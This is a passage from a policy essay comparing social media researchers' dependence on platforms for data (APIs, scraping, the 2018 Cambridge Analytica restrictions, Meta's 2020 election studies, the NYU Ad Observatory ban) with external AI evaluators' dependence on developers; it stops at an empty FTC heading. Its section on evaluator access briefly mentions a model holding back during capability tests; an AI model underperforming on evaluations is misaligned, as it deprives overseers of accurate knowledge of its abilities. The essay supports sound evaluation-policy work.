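# Platform-controlled data access for social media researchers as a precedent for AI evaluators

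## How researchers get data from companies, and who decides

Social media companies hold much more data about their services than outsiders can see. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stores what people post, which posts its software showed each user, and what the user did next. X (formerly Twitter) and TikTok keep similar records. Academics, journalists and civil society groups use some of this data to study election propaganda, hate speech or health rumours. For most of the past fifteen years, the companies decided what to share, with whom and for how long, and from 2018 they withdrew much of the access they had given. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation of online services, has since made some of this sharing a legal duty.

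Like social media researchers, AI evaluators depend on the companies they study. Evaluators are people or organizations outside the developer that test an AI model or review the developer's safety claims. They mostly care about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and for many of these only the developer has access to anything beyond the finished product. Social media research has the longer history, so its terms are worth learning first.

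### What each route to platform data can show

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a platform's feed algorithm, the software that picks and orders the posts each user sees, makes false news spread further. She needs to know which false stories circulated and who saw them. She also needs to know what the same people would have seen under a different ordering, which is much harder to find out because it never happened.

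An application programming interface (API) lets a program request data from a company's systems, on terms the company sets. From around 2010 many platforms opened their APIs to anyone, and Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Post-API Age*, describe the period as a golden age. Twitter offered the most generous access, eventually letting approved academics collect up to 10 million tweets a month. That cap still blocked some projects, according to researchers at a workshop held by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit (Vogus, 2022, *Improving Researcher Access to Digital Data*). With an API like Twitter's, our researcher can collect public posts that link to sources known to spread falsehoods and count the retweets.

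Researchers who use a platform's API usually cannot see how many people viewed a post. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, which draws on data from 2007 to 2019, could not separate how much people engaged with a post from how many people the platform had shown it to, because view counts became available only after data collection ended. This makes it very hard to study the feed's influence, since a heavily shared false story may owe its success to the algorithm or to its readers, and the API data look the same in both cases. The company can also change or close an API whenever it likes. Vogus's researchers also worried about a "streetlight effect", in which people study the platforms that offer APIs and then generalise to those that do not.

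Some companies offer a dashboard, a website where approved users can search and chart posts without writing code. The best known was CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for following public pages and groups, which Meta shut down in 2024. Users could see reactions, comments and shares, so they could tell when an unreliable page was getting more engagement than a newspaper. CrowdTangle covered only pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers, and it did not show what kinds of people engaged with a post. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) aimed to fill that second gap.

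Scraping, the automated collection of what a website displays without using the company's API, reveals more about the algorithm when the researcher controls the account being shown the content. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with fake accounts primed with either Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks they gathered more than 280,000 recommendations and found systematic differences between what the two groups of accounts received. TikTok suits this design because its main feed consists almost entirely of the algorithm's choices. But a fake account shows only what the algorithm recommends to an invented viewer, not how many real people resemble that viewer or how the videos affect them. A company can't switch off scraping as it can an API, but it can put up technical barriers and forbid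 scraping in its terms.

Researchers get data from real users through data donation, in which users voluntarily share a record of what a platform showed them or holds about them. Data protection law in the EU and parts of the United States entitles people to a copy of their own data, and *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) describes how volunteers download that copy and pass it on. Other donors install a browser extension that records pages as they load. The company has little control over the legal download but much more over the extension, which depends on the page's code. Bruns recounts in *After the 'APIcalypse'* that in early 2019 Facebook rewrote its page code so that a plugin from the investigative newsroom ProPublica, built to collect political adverts, could no longer recognise them. ProPublica updated the plugin and Facebook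 countered again. Relying on volunteers also skews the sample, and one of Vogus's researchers found elderly people hard to recruit.

An extension can also change a feed without the platform's cooperation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide for researchers, describes how the extension captures the feed, reorders or edits it, and displays the altered version. Researchers can randomly assign who sees the altered feed and compare the groups, which none of the methods described so far allows. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms this way on Facebook, X and Reddit. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension between July and September 2024, 9,386 kept it for at least a week. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, which excluded many ordinary phone users. The algorithms started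 with the first 50 to 100 posts or comments that the platform sent, so outsiders can measure how reordering affects people, but mostly within a selection the company has already made.

A researcher who wants to change how a platform selects posts needs a joint study, in which company staff run the experiment on the live service and academics help design and interpret it. Meta did this around the 2020 US election. In one of the resulting papers, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users then saw more untrustworthy content on both platforms.

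Taken alone, that result answers our question with a no, because the algorithm was limiting the spread of false news. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, object that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to slow false claims of voter fraud, and that the study did not account for them. If they are right, the study measured the algorithm while it was limiting false news more than usual. A joint study is the only route that lets researchers vary the real algorithm for real users, but it is also the one in which the company controls what is being studied. The company can also prevent such a study by declining to take part.

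X added something unusual in March 2023 when it published a major portion of its ranking code. The code predicts how likely a user is to like, retweet or reply to a post, multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … 

In the 2023 version of X's ranking formula, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. In an invented example, a post with a 1% chance of a reply, 10% of a retweet and 30% of a like scores 0.135 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.385. Another post, with chances of 2%, 2% and 10%, scores 0.34 and ranks lower, although it is twice as likely to get a reply. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, argue that this weighting favours unreliable sources, which draw more of their engagement from quick clicks. In their sample, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility tweets and 46.4% on high-credibility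 tweets with the same total engagement.

Li and Gao had no access to X's production logs, so they rebuilt the algorithm and simulated it on tweets from the 2024 election. Changing the weights either had little effect on the gap in exposure or widened it. Withholding amplification until a post looked likely to draw replies or quotes narrowed the gap. This is a real improvement on guessing from outside, but a simulation cannot confirm what the live system did, and the study seems to overestimate how much thought goes into replies on X. X also controls when its published code becomes outdated. In August 2026, it published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0.

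### Terms of service

Terms of service restrict most of these methods. The company alone writes this contract, which people accept when they open an account or request an API key. *In Critical Condition* (Scott and Seiling, 2025) reports that X, YouTube, Meta and TikTok all prohibit scraping, even in the public interest. Data donation can also breach the terms. A researcher who breaches them risks losing the account she works from or facing a legal claim. Vogus's researchers pointed out that these risks weigh most on freelancers and people at poorer institutions, who have no lawyer to ask.

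The terms can also restrict what researchers study and publish. Scott and Seiling found that researchers using the official data programmes may have to agree not to derive insights about YouTube's "usage, revenue" or other business matters, disclose aggregated data from TikTok, or monitor sensitive events on X. Read literally, the X clause would rule out much of what researchers want X data for. Researchers have also found gaps and errors in official data by comparing them with data they scraped themselves, so a company that enforces the ban on scraping removes a check on the data it supplies.

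### Cambridge Analytica and the restrictions of 2018

Platforms had reduced data access before 2018, but a scandal about a Facebook app reshaped it. The app's developer, Aleksandr Kogan, was a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge. He went into business with the parent group of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that wanted to infer voters' personalities from the pages they had "liked".

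The first version of Facebook's main API, the Graph API, let an app collect data on the person who installed it and on all that person's friends, even if they had never used the app. In April 2014 Facebook announced a stricter version without the friends' data, but let existing apps keep the old access for a year. Kogan repurposed an existing app from his university lab. *Opinion of the Commission*, written by Phillips for the US Federal Trade Commission, describes what followed. A survey firm recruited Americans for a few dollars each. About half at first refused to hand over their Facebook data, so the app added an assurance that it would not download names or anything identifiable. It then collected their Facebook user IDs anyway. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people authorised the app, which also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook demanded deletion after press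 reports in December 2015. The story became a scandal only on 17 March 2018, when *The Guardian* published an investigation, and Facebook later paid a $5 billion penalty in a related case.

On 4 April 2018, Facebook's chief technology officer, Schroepfer (2018), put the number of people affected at up to 87 million and announced nine changes in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook*. Apps could no longer read an event's guest list or wall posts, or see a group's members. They would also need Facebook's approval to read public pages. The same day, Archibong (2018) told developers in *API and Other Platform Product Changes* that apps then using the Events and Groups APIs would lose access at once, and that programs could no longer search for pages or groups. Facebook also shut down Instagram's old API that day, almost four months early.

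Research tools lost access along with the marketing apps. Netvizz, which the Amsterdam scholar Bernhard Rieder had built and many researchers studying Facebook relied on, failed the new review for reasons Facebook never made clear. According to Mimizuka and colleagues, the changes left no way to collect Facebook data systematically while complying with the platform's terms. In July, Twitter began requiring detailed statements of purpose from anyone who wanted to use its API.

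Facebook had good reason in 2018 to restrict access to guest lists and group membership, which expose people who never agreed to share their data. Privacy was a much weaker justification for restricting access to posts on public pages, which anyone could read in a browser. Scholars protested at the time, in Internet Policy Review's *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, that independent and sometimes critical research would suffer most. Bruns went further and suspected the platforms of using the Cambridge Analytica scandal to escape scrutiny. In a 2026 lecture, *Nearly a Decade after the APIcalypse*, he still called it a "convenient excuse". The timing supports his suspicion, though motive is harder to establish. Facebook had already announced in 2014 that it would close the loophole that let apps collect data about users' friends, so the 2018 cuts closed other things.

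Access dependence means that a researcher or evaluator needs access that the company they study can refuse or withdraw. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Michael Wagner, the independent observer of Meta's 2020 election project, described its academics as having "independence by permission". Nobody dictated their conclusions, but they needed Meta's permission to do the work. Mimizuka and colleagues apply the phrase to researchers without a partnership, since they also lose their data if the company withdraws access.

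### Kinds of access to an AI model

An evaluator might want to know whether a model could help an amateur carry out a cyberattack. Anyone can ask the public product for that help, but it will probably refuse. The refusal is little evidence of what the model can do, because developers train models to decline such requests and add filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous prompts and answers. Limits on the number of queries can also leave evaluators with too few results for sound statistics, and they can't test the public product until it is on sale.

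API access before release solves the problem of timing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call this black-box access, because the evaluator sends prompts and reads outputs but cannot see the model's internals. The developer can also switch off the classifiers or supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. If that version cannot plan an attack either, the evaluator has learned something about the model's capability. The developer can also share the model's raw written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer, which helps the evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back.

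Grey-box access exposes part of a model's workings. The evaluator may see the probability the model gives each possible next word, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data she chooses to draw out hidden abilities. White-box access exposes everything, including the network's internal activity as it computes. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with deeper access to find more of the dangerous capabilities that prompting alone would miss. They also explain that developers are cautious because an evaluator could leak a way around the safeguards, reconstruct parts of a proprietary design, or misuse a model that no longer refuses harmful requests. Access also depends on time, since evaluators mostly run existing tests if they have a week but can build new ones if they have a month.

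Evaluators cannot answer some questions by prompting a model, such as whether its developer follows its own safety policy or whether internal tests gave a worse result than the published one. For these they need access to documents and staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors see governance records and training processes and interview employees. According to the paper, developers that share non-public material typically do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluation work.

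Social media researchers built a field on access that companies could withdraw, and evaluators of frontier AI models may be doing the same now. If the two positions are alike in the ways that matter, what happened to platform data between 2018 and 2024 is evidence of how well voluntary access to AI models will last, and the EU's attempt to give researchers a right to data, instead of requiring companies' permission, is evidence of what could replace it.

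## Meta's partnership with academics on the 2020 US election

### Social Science One

In April 2018, while Facebook was cutting off apps, it backed a new way of sharing data with academics. Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One as an intermediary between the company and researchers. Facebook would supply the data, academic committees would help decide who used it and for what, and charitable foundations would pay for the research. Facebook gave up any right to approve findings before publication.

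The main dataset did not arrive until February 2020. It covered web links that people had shared publicly on Facebook about 100 times or more, and gave the number of users who had viewed, clicked or shared each one. Facebook added random noise to these counts so that nobody could work out what a particular person had done. Researchers who had lost access to the API two years earlier now had view counts, which the API had never provided.

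In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, noticed that the American figures did not match a report Facebook had published about its most-viewed content. That September Facebook admitted that the figures left out about half of its American users, the ones whose political leaning it had not been able to estimate. Anyone who had used the data to study what Americans read had been studying only the more politically active ones. Facebook blamed a technical error, and nobody has shown otherwise. Researchers had used the figures for a year and a half with no way to check them against the underlying records, and Giglietto caught the mistake only because Facebook happened to publish a second set of figures.

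### The terms of the 2020 study

By then, members of Social Science One were well into a more ambitious project with the company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*, King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the project. Both chaired Social Science One committees. Stroud and Tucker chose 15 more academics, mostly fellow members, and nearly everyone they asked agreed to join. Meta could not veto their choices, but it was already familiar with the group they were choosing from. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told Hendrix that one could argue these people were "pre-vetted by Meta".

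The supplement to *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), one of the project's papers, gives the fullest account of the terms. Meta paid the costs, including the fees for participants and for NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The academics took no money from Meta, even for student assistants. They also turned down temporary jobs at the company, which often give outsiders who work with platforms access to raw data. This kept them financially independent, but they lost the chance to hold the records themselves.

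Planning began in March 2020, with a mandate to study how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's election. The academics proposed ideas, Meta's researchers advised on what was feasible, and together they chose four areas: misinformation and knowledge, polarization, political participation, and beliefs about democracy. For each paper, a few academics served as "core authors" and had the final say if the team disagreed about the plan or the text.

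Some of the academics wanted to invent new features and test whether these reduced polarization or helped people tell true claims from false ones, but Meta "wasn't on board with that", Wagner told Hendrix. So the experiments removed or turned down things Facebook already had. The project did not test whether a better feed was possible, and the researchers who later tested new ranking algorithms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to use a browser extension.

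Meta's staff also produced the data, writing the code that turned raw records into tables. The academics reviewed the code, watched results appear on a shared screen and, where they could, reran analyses in a clean room, a secure computing environment that lets researchers analyse data but not take it out. This arrangement catches mistakes in code but is much less useful for finding gaps in what Meta recorded, kept or offered. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 49 networks of fake or misleading accounts. Meta had identified all 49 and decided which accounts belonged to them, and some networks may be missing because Meta had not preserved the data.

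Before analyzing any data, the team registered each study with the Open Science Foundation, stating which outcomes it would measure and how. The plans stayed sealed until publication. Pre-registration stops researchers from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked, and a company from quietly leaving out an outcome it dislikes. It also makes departures from the plan visible. Allcott and colleagues had planned to report how many minutes a day people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but Meta regarded minutes as sensitive business information, so the paper gives time relative to the sample average.

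Meta reviewed the plans for legal, privacy and feasibility problems before anyone had seen a result. It could later read a finished paper and ask for confidential or personal information to be removed, but it could not block publication because of the findings. It asked for no changes to the advertising paper. Wagner, whom Meta did not pay, had access to the meetings, drafts and emails. His role somewhat resembled that of the embedded assessors some AI developers now admit, except that he observed the research process rather than examining the developer itself.

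### What the experiments found

Meta recruited most participants by putting an invitation at the top of people's feeds in August and September 2020. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), 14.6 million Facebook users saw it and 193,880, or 1.3%, agreed to take part. The researchers weighted the answers so that the sample resembled Facebook's users in party, education and other measurable ways, but weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences between the people who agreed and those who didn't.

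Most of the results are in standard deviations, which measure how much people in the sample differ from one another. For scale, college graduates in the advertising study scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on political knowledge than everyone else. Several studies also measured affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

The experiment that gave some users a chronological feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* reports that these users spent substantially less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, and uncivil content fell by almost half. The share of content from sources on the user's own political side fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. The researchers had predicted that the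 chronological feed would reduce polarization, but it had no statistically significant effect on polarization, knowledge or turnout.

Another experiment removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Many critics saw resharing as the place to intervene because it is how posts go viral. According to Iyer's summary, people without reshares saw less from untrustworthy sources, but they also saw less political news and, within the sample, knew less about current events. Their polarization and their trust in the media did not measurably change.

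Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the "echo chamber" theory, which holds that people grow more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users over the same three months, the team ranked posts from friends, pages and groups that shared a treated user's political leaning lower in that user's feed. On a typical day, such sources supplied 92 of the 255 posts a treated user saw, compared with 143 of 267 in the control group. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes, and the study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. Treated users were also more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw, so their interest in such posts probably did not come from the feed.

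Nyhan and colleagues only reduced like-minded content, because increasing it seemed unethical. They therefore did not test what happens when a feed becomes more one-sided, which is what critics of Facebook worry about. They acknowledge that the effects of increasing and reducing like-minded content may not be symmetrical.

The deactivation study covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The team offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Leaving Facebook lowered people's knowledge of recent news by 0.098 standard deviations. It also slightly improved their ability to spot false claims, though this effect was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations on both platforms, which was not significant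 either. A working paper listed on the *US 2020 Election Study* page of CSMaP, the New York University centre that Tucker co-directs, found that people who left Facebook reported being 0.060 standard deviations happier on an index that also covered anxiety and depression.

The deactivation study also estimated how leaving Facebook affected votes for president. It scored a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by an estimated 0.026, a shift of 2.6 percentage points in the margin toward Biden. The p-value was 0.015, below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. But the study tested many outcomes, and some will look significant by chance. After correcting for this, the paper got 0.076 and counted the effect as not significant.

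Allcott and colleagues removed all political adverts for six weeks from the feeds of some of their 36,906 Facebook and 25,925 Instagram participants. For another group of Facebook users, they removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using the campaigns' own data, such as lists of supporters. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 23 political adverts a week. Removing political adverts had no detectable effect on any of nine main outcomes, including turnout, knowledge and views of Trump. The study could rule out effects on polarization above 0.043 standard deviations. That is about two years of growth in US affective polarization, which the paper cites as having risen by an estimated 0.021 a year since 1978.

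The adverts may still have been worth buying, even if their effect was too small for a survey to detect. Nearly half of the presidential ones asked for donations, and campaigns mostly showed them to people who already agreed. The results are consistent with a return of up to 30 net votes per $1,000, and an earlier study estimated a return of about six for television advertising.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment. For three months the team hid posts from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. This cut participants' exposure to those sources by about 70%, but again attitudes did not measurably change. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media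 is rare* (2026) that the experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only after Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing misinformation twice, so sources they never caught stayed in the feed.

Meta expected the first papers in mid-2021 at the earliest, but they came out in July 2023. The project planned 16 or 17 papers, depending on the source. Six years after the election, at least nine have appeared in journals, along with the working paper on happiness.

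### Wagner's report

Wagner watched 350 online meetings and interviewed 41 people. He concluded in *Science*, alongside the first papers, that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but that nobody should copy the arrangement. He is blunter in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, where he says "independence by permission" is "not independent at all".

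He set out four conditions for a truly independent study of a platform. The company would not provide all the funding, and the researchers would hold the raw data, be able to learn from people inside the company how the platform works, and decide what gets done first. The project clearly failed the first two conditions but came closer to meeting the other two.

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything, though he saw them eagerly suggest methods. One episode fits the former employees' description. The academics leading one paper had asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta had refused to provide it for individuals. After *Science* accepted the paper, an academic said it would have been nice to have network data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have done network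 data. A different kind existed, and another team in the same project was using it. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held back or the two groups had misunderstood each other. In either case, outsiders who don't know what data a company stores can't ask for it precisely, and they lose out.

Meta's researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on feeds to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. Three of the first four papers were such experiments, and news headlines suggested that Facebook might not have ruined politics. The order also has an ordinary explanation, since experiments need less merging of data and journals like them. The academics agreed to it, though they could have started with the paper that mapped Facebook's whole information system, which its lead author, an assistant professor, needed for tenure.

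Papers published since then make it less convincing that Meta ordered the releases to bury unfavorable results, at least for the experiments. The later experiments also found little effect, so Meta was not hiding large experimental effects in the later papers. The fourth paper in the first batch was also unflattering. It found that conservative and liberal audiences for political news on Facebook were heavily segregated, and more so in what the algorithm showed people than in what they could have seen. Still, the paper by Appel and colleagues, which found that deceptive networks had reached 37 million Facebook users, did not appear until 2026. Its results would have been more useful before the 2024 presidential election.

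Refusing Meta's money helped the academics' credibility, but Wagner doubts the approach would work elsewhere. The American team could forgo payment and use university resources to hire assistants and even a public relations firm. Researchers in poorer countries mostly can't, and no similar project studied their elections.

### Meta's account

Meta has always said that the academics were independent. In its August 2020 announcement, Facebook promised that they "won't answer to Facebook" and that it would not restrict their questions or conclusions. Three years later Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that no technology company had ever opened itself so transparently to peer-reviewed research. The political scientist Kevin Munger counted 18 uses of "independent" in the company's press release.

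Meta's claim that it did not restrict the academics' conclusions holds up. UW-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views* reports that Wagner found the company had mostly kept its promises, and no academic on the project has said that Meta altered a finding. Its promise not to restrict their questions is harder to defend, because it refused to let the team test new features. Meta also decided which independent researchers to allow on its platform. In August 2021, while the partnership's papers were still unwritten or in draft, it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political adverts without its permission.

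The sharpest dispute was over what the results meant. Clegg (2023) wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that they added to a body of research showing little sign that the main features of Facebook and Instagram "alone cause" harmful polarization or meaningfully change political attitudes. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers came out, but waited after Stroud and Tucker objected strongly. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner told Hendrix that the journal was right.

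Because of the word "alone", that sentence rejects only the view that social media is the sole cause of polarization, and Wagner said he knew of nobody serious who held that view. The claim about meaningful effects goes beyond what the experiments could show. Each experiment changed individual users' feeds for a few weeks or months and left everyone else's as they were. If Facebook had already changed how politicians campaign or what newspapers choose to cover, those changes would have affected the treated users and the control group alike, so comparing the two groups would not have detected them. Three months of a changed feed also can't undo ten years of use. Wagner added that the run-up to a presidential election is probably the worst time to look for a fall in polarization.

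The experiments show that several popular remedies did not reduce polarization within months, but that is far from enough to clear the platform. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* argues that the company's own leaked documents are far more compelling evidence about its role in politics than these limited findings.

### The emergency changes to the feed

Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes around the election. Bagchi and colleagues based their objection to the chronological-feed paper on these changes. The changes also matter for the project's other feed experiments, because they too compared an altered feed with the ordinary one.

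To estimate their effect, the critics used the links dataset that Facebook had created for Social Science One. They rated news outlets for reliability and tracked how often users viewed stories from each. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than before. That period covers more than half of the chronological-feed experiment.

By a rough estimate, the critique shrinks the effect that Guess and colleagues found without reversing it. They had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, so for every 100 such posts in the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed would show 59. If the emergency measures cut the algorithm's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, the usual algorithm would have shown about 78, which is 22% fewer than the chronological feed.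 If the measures applied only from 3 November, it would have shown about 68, or 32% fewer. The estimate is only approximate because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and other things changed that autumn.

Guess and colleagues did caution that their results might have differed "if a different content ranking system were used as an alternative" to the existing algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues quote this caveat and, with some justification, find it insufficient. It concerns a different experiment, whereas they object that the comparison group changed during this one. Both groups were studied over the same weeks, so the difference between them was real for that autumn, but most readers mistook it for the difference between a chronological feed and normal Facebook.

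How Meta's measures affect the findings about attitudes depends on the experiment. Because the algorithmic feed contained unusually little misinformation, switching to a chronological feed increased people's exposure to it more than it normally would, yet their attitudes didn't shift. That arguably makes the null result stronger. The measures have the opposite effect on the experiment that removed untrustworthy sources. Rizoiu notes that Meta had already cleaned up the feed, so the experiment removed less than it would have in an ordinary year.

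A December 2024 paper by the project's own researchers, which Iyer summarises, also found signs of the measures. Views of the most widely shared misinformation fell almost to zero in the two weeks before the election, at about the time Meta was introducing the measures. They may therefore have started before 3 November and covered more of the experiment than the critics assumed.

Pre-registration did not prevent this problem, because it bound the researchers to their plan but Meta had no duty to register changes to the platform. The timing and effect of most of the 63 measures are still not public. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better. They do not accuse Meta of having done so, and false claims of fraud were reason enough for an emergency response. They could check the baseline only because they had a second source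 of Meta's data, which, as of September 2024, Facebook had not updated since 2022.

### Munger's critique

Munger, who works at the European University Institute, thinks the experiments are beautiful but doubts that anyone can use them. In his 2024 essay *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, he argues that knowledge about platforms becomes outdated because the platforms change so fast. Scientists normally test whether a result generalizes by repeating the study elsewhere. Nobody can repeat these experiments, because Meta is unlikely to agree again and the Facebook and Instagram of 2020 no longer exist. The chronological-feed experiment, for instance, predates Instagram's shift towards a heavily algorithmic feed.

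The newest paper supports his point. Its treatment relied on fact-checkers to identify repeat offenders, and Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025. The paper acknowledges, in a passage Rizoiu quotes, that the intervention "is no longer possible" there.

Munger's later article, *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (2025), adds two criticisms of the research itself. First, the papers don't agree on what an "echo chamber" is. One treats it as exposure to like-minded sources, and another as something that people's social connections produce. Second, the strict statistical tests favoured findings of no effect, which happened to suit Meta. Munger's example is a 2.6-point shift in the Trump vote, which could decide a close election but which the study was too small to detect reliably after correcting for all the other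 tests.

Munger is right about the vote, and it would have been better to report that result as unresolved than to group it with the null results. The statistical correction is harder to fault. Without it, a project that tested hundreds of outcomes would have produced many false positives, and its critics would have said so. Munger also objects to the deactivation paper's claim that it can "constrain the discussion" of social media and democracy, and asks what people were saying before that they can't say now. One answer is that a chronological feed would make Americans less polarized within a few months. That was a reasonable expectation before 2023, and the researchers themselves had predicted it.

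Munger reports that Meta spent around $20–25 million on the project, about 0.019% of its 2023 revenue. He argues that regulators should compel platforms to measure and disclose their own effects instead of waiting for academics to catch up. That would solve the problem of speed, but the company would still produce the numbers, as it did when Facebook supplied Social Science One with data on only half of its American users. Outsiders would still need enough access to notice such gaps.

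## Facebook's ban on the NYU Ad Observatory

While Meta's academic partners were working on the election studies, a team at New York University (NYU) was checking Facebook's political advertising data without the company's permission. The team asked users to share the adverts Facebook showed them, and found that the company's public archive was incomplete. Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts in August 2021.

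### How Ad Observer worked

After the 2016 election Facebook opened the Ad Library, a public archive of political adverts. It listed who had paid for each advert, when it ran and where the people who saw it lived. It left out targeting, the criteria an advertiser had used to choose its audience, such as "married men". Facebook showed some of these criteria to individual users, who could click on an advert to find out why they were seeing it. Ad Observer, a browser extension, copied the advert and the explanation and sent them to NYU.

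The extension grew out of the ProPublica plugin that Facebook had fought in 2019. Julia Angwin, who led the team that built the plugin, describes in The Markup's *Facebook vs. Independent Research* (2021) how NYU took over the project. Laura Edelson, a doctoral student in computer science, and Damon McCoy, an associate professor, ran the new version, which also covered YouTube. About 16,000 people had installed it by August 2021.

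The extension recorded each advert, its targeting, and the advertiser's name and page. Volunteers could add demographic details, but the extension didn't ask for these by default. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension twice before recommending it. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* reports that the extension collected no personal posts and nothing about volunteers' friends. The code was public, so Facebook could check this too.

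The volunteers saw only a small fraction of Facebook's adverts, and most of the data on the team's public website, the Ad Observatory, came from the Ad Library. But the extension was very good for auditing the library. If a volunteer's browser had displayed a political advert that was missing from the library, that single copy was enough to prove the omission, so it mattered little that the volunteers were not a representative sample.

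In *Testimony of Laura Edelson, NYU Cybersecurity for Democracy* (2021), Edelson told a House subcommittee that the volunteers' data showed more than 100,000 political adverts missing. Facebook deliberately excluded adverts from organisations it classed as news publishers, and posts that advertisers paid influencers to promote. Other adverts were missing because the advertiser hadn't declared them as political and Facebook hadn't noticed. Edelson told The Markup that Facebook caught about 90% of undeclared adverts, which she considered pretty good, but the rest still numbered in the hundreds of thousands. According to Mozilla's download page for the extension, *Ad Observer*, the team also found job adverts targeted to exclude women.

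### From the letter to the ban

Facebook first told the team in summer 2020 that it objected to the extension. On 16 October, less than three weeks before the presidential election, it sent Edelson and McCoy a letter demanding that they stop collecting data and delete what they had. Stratechery's *Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory, Facebook's FTC Decrees, Tradeoffs and Politics* quotes the letter, in which Facebook rejects scraping tools "no matter how well-intentioned" and threatens "additional enforcement action". The researchers had 45 days to comply but refused, and Edelson said they would stop only if Facebook published the targeting data itself. The two sides kept negotiating until the last week of July 2021.

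On 3 August Facebook disabled the accounts, apps and pages associated with the project. According to the Knight Institute (2021), a free-speech organisation at Columbia University whose lawyers represent the researchers, this happened hours after Edelson told the company that the team was studying disinformation about the 6 January attack on the US Capitol. The timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it, because Facebook had been threatening action for more than nine months.

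The extension kept running after the ban, but the team lost access to the Ad Library API and CrowdTangle. Facebook gives researchers access to both through their personal accounts, and it had closed the accounts of Edelson, McCoy and their lead engineer. Colleagues at NYU could not share the data with them because the terms forbid sharing it with anyone who lacks their own permission. Edelson's team had used Facebook's data to show that posts from misinformation sources drew six times as much engagement as factual news during the 2020 election.

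The ban also disabled the public website and a private tool that civil society groups used to monitor misinformation and hate. Edelson said it had cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got their advertising data through the project, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook shuts down research, blames user privacy rules* (2021). She later said in *Before Laura Edelson was the DOJ's chief antitrust technologist*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, that the team had been about a week from launching a version for the German election.

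### The FTC order

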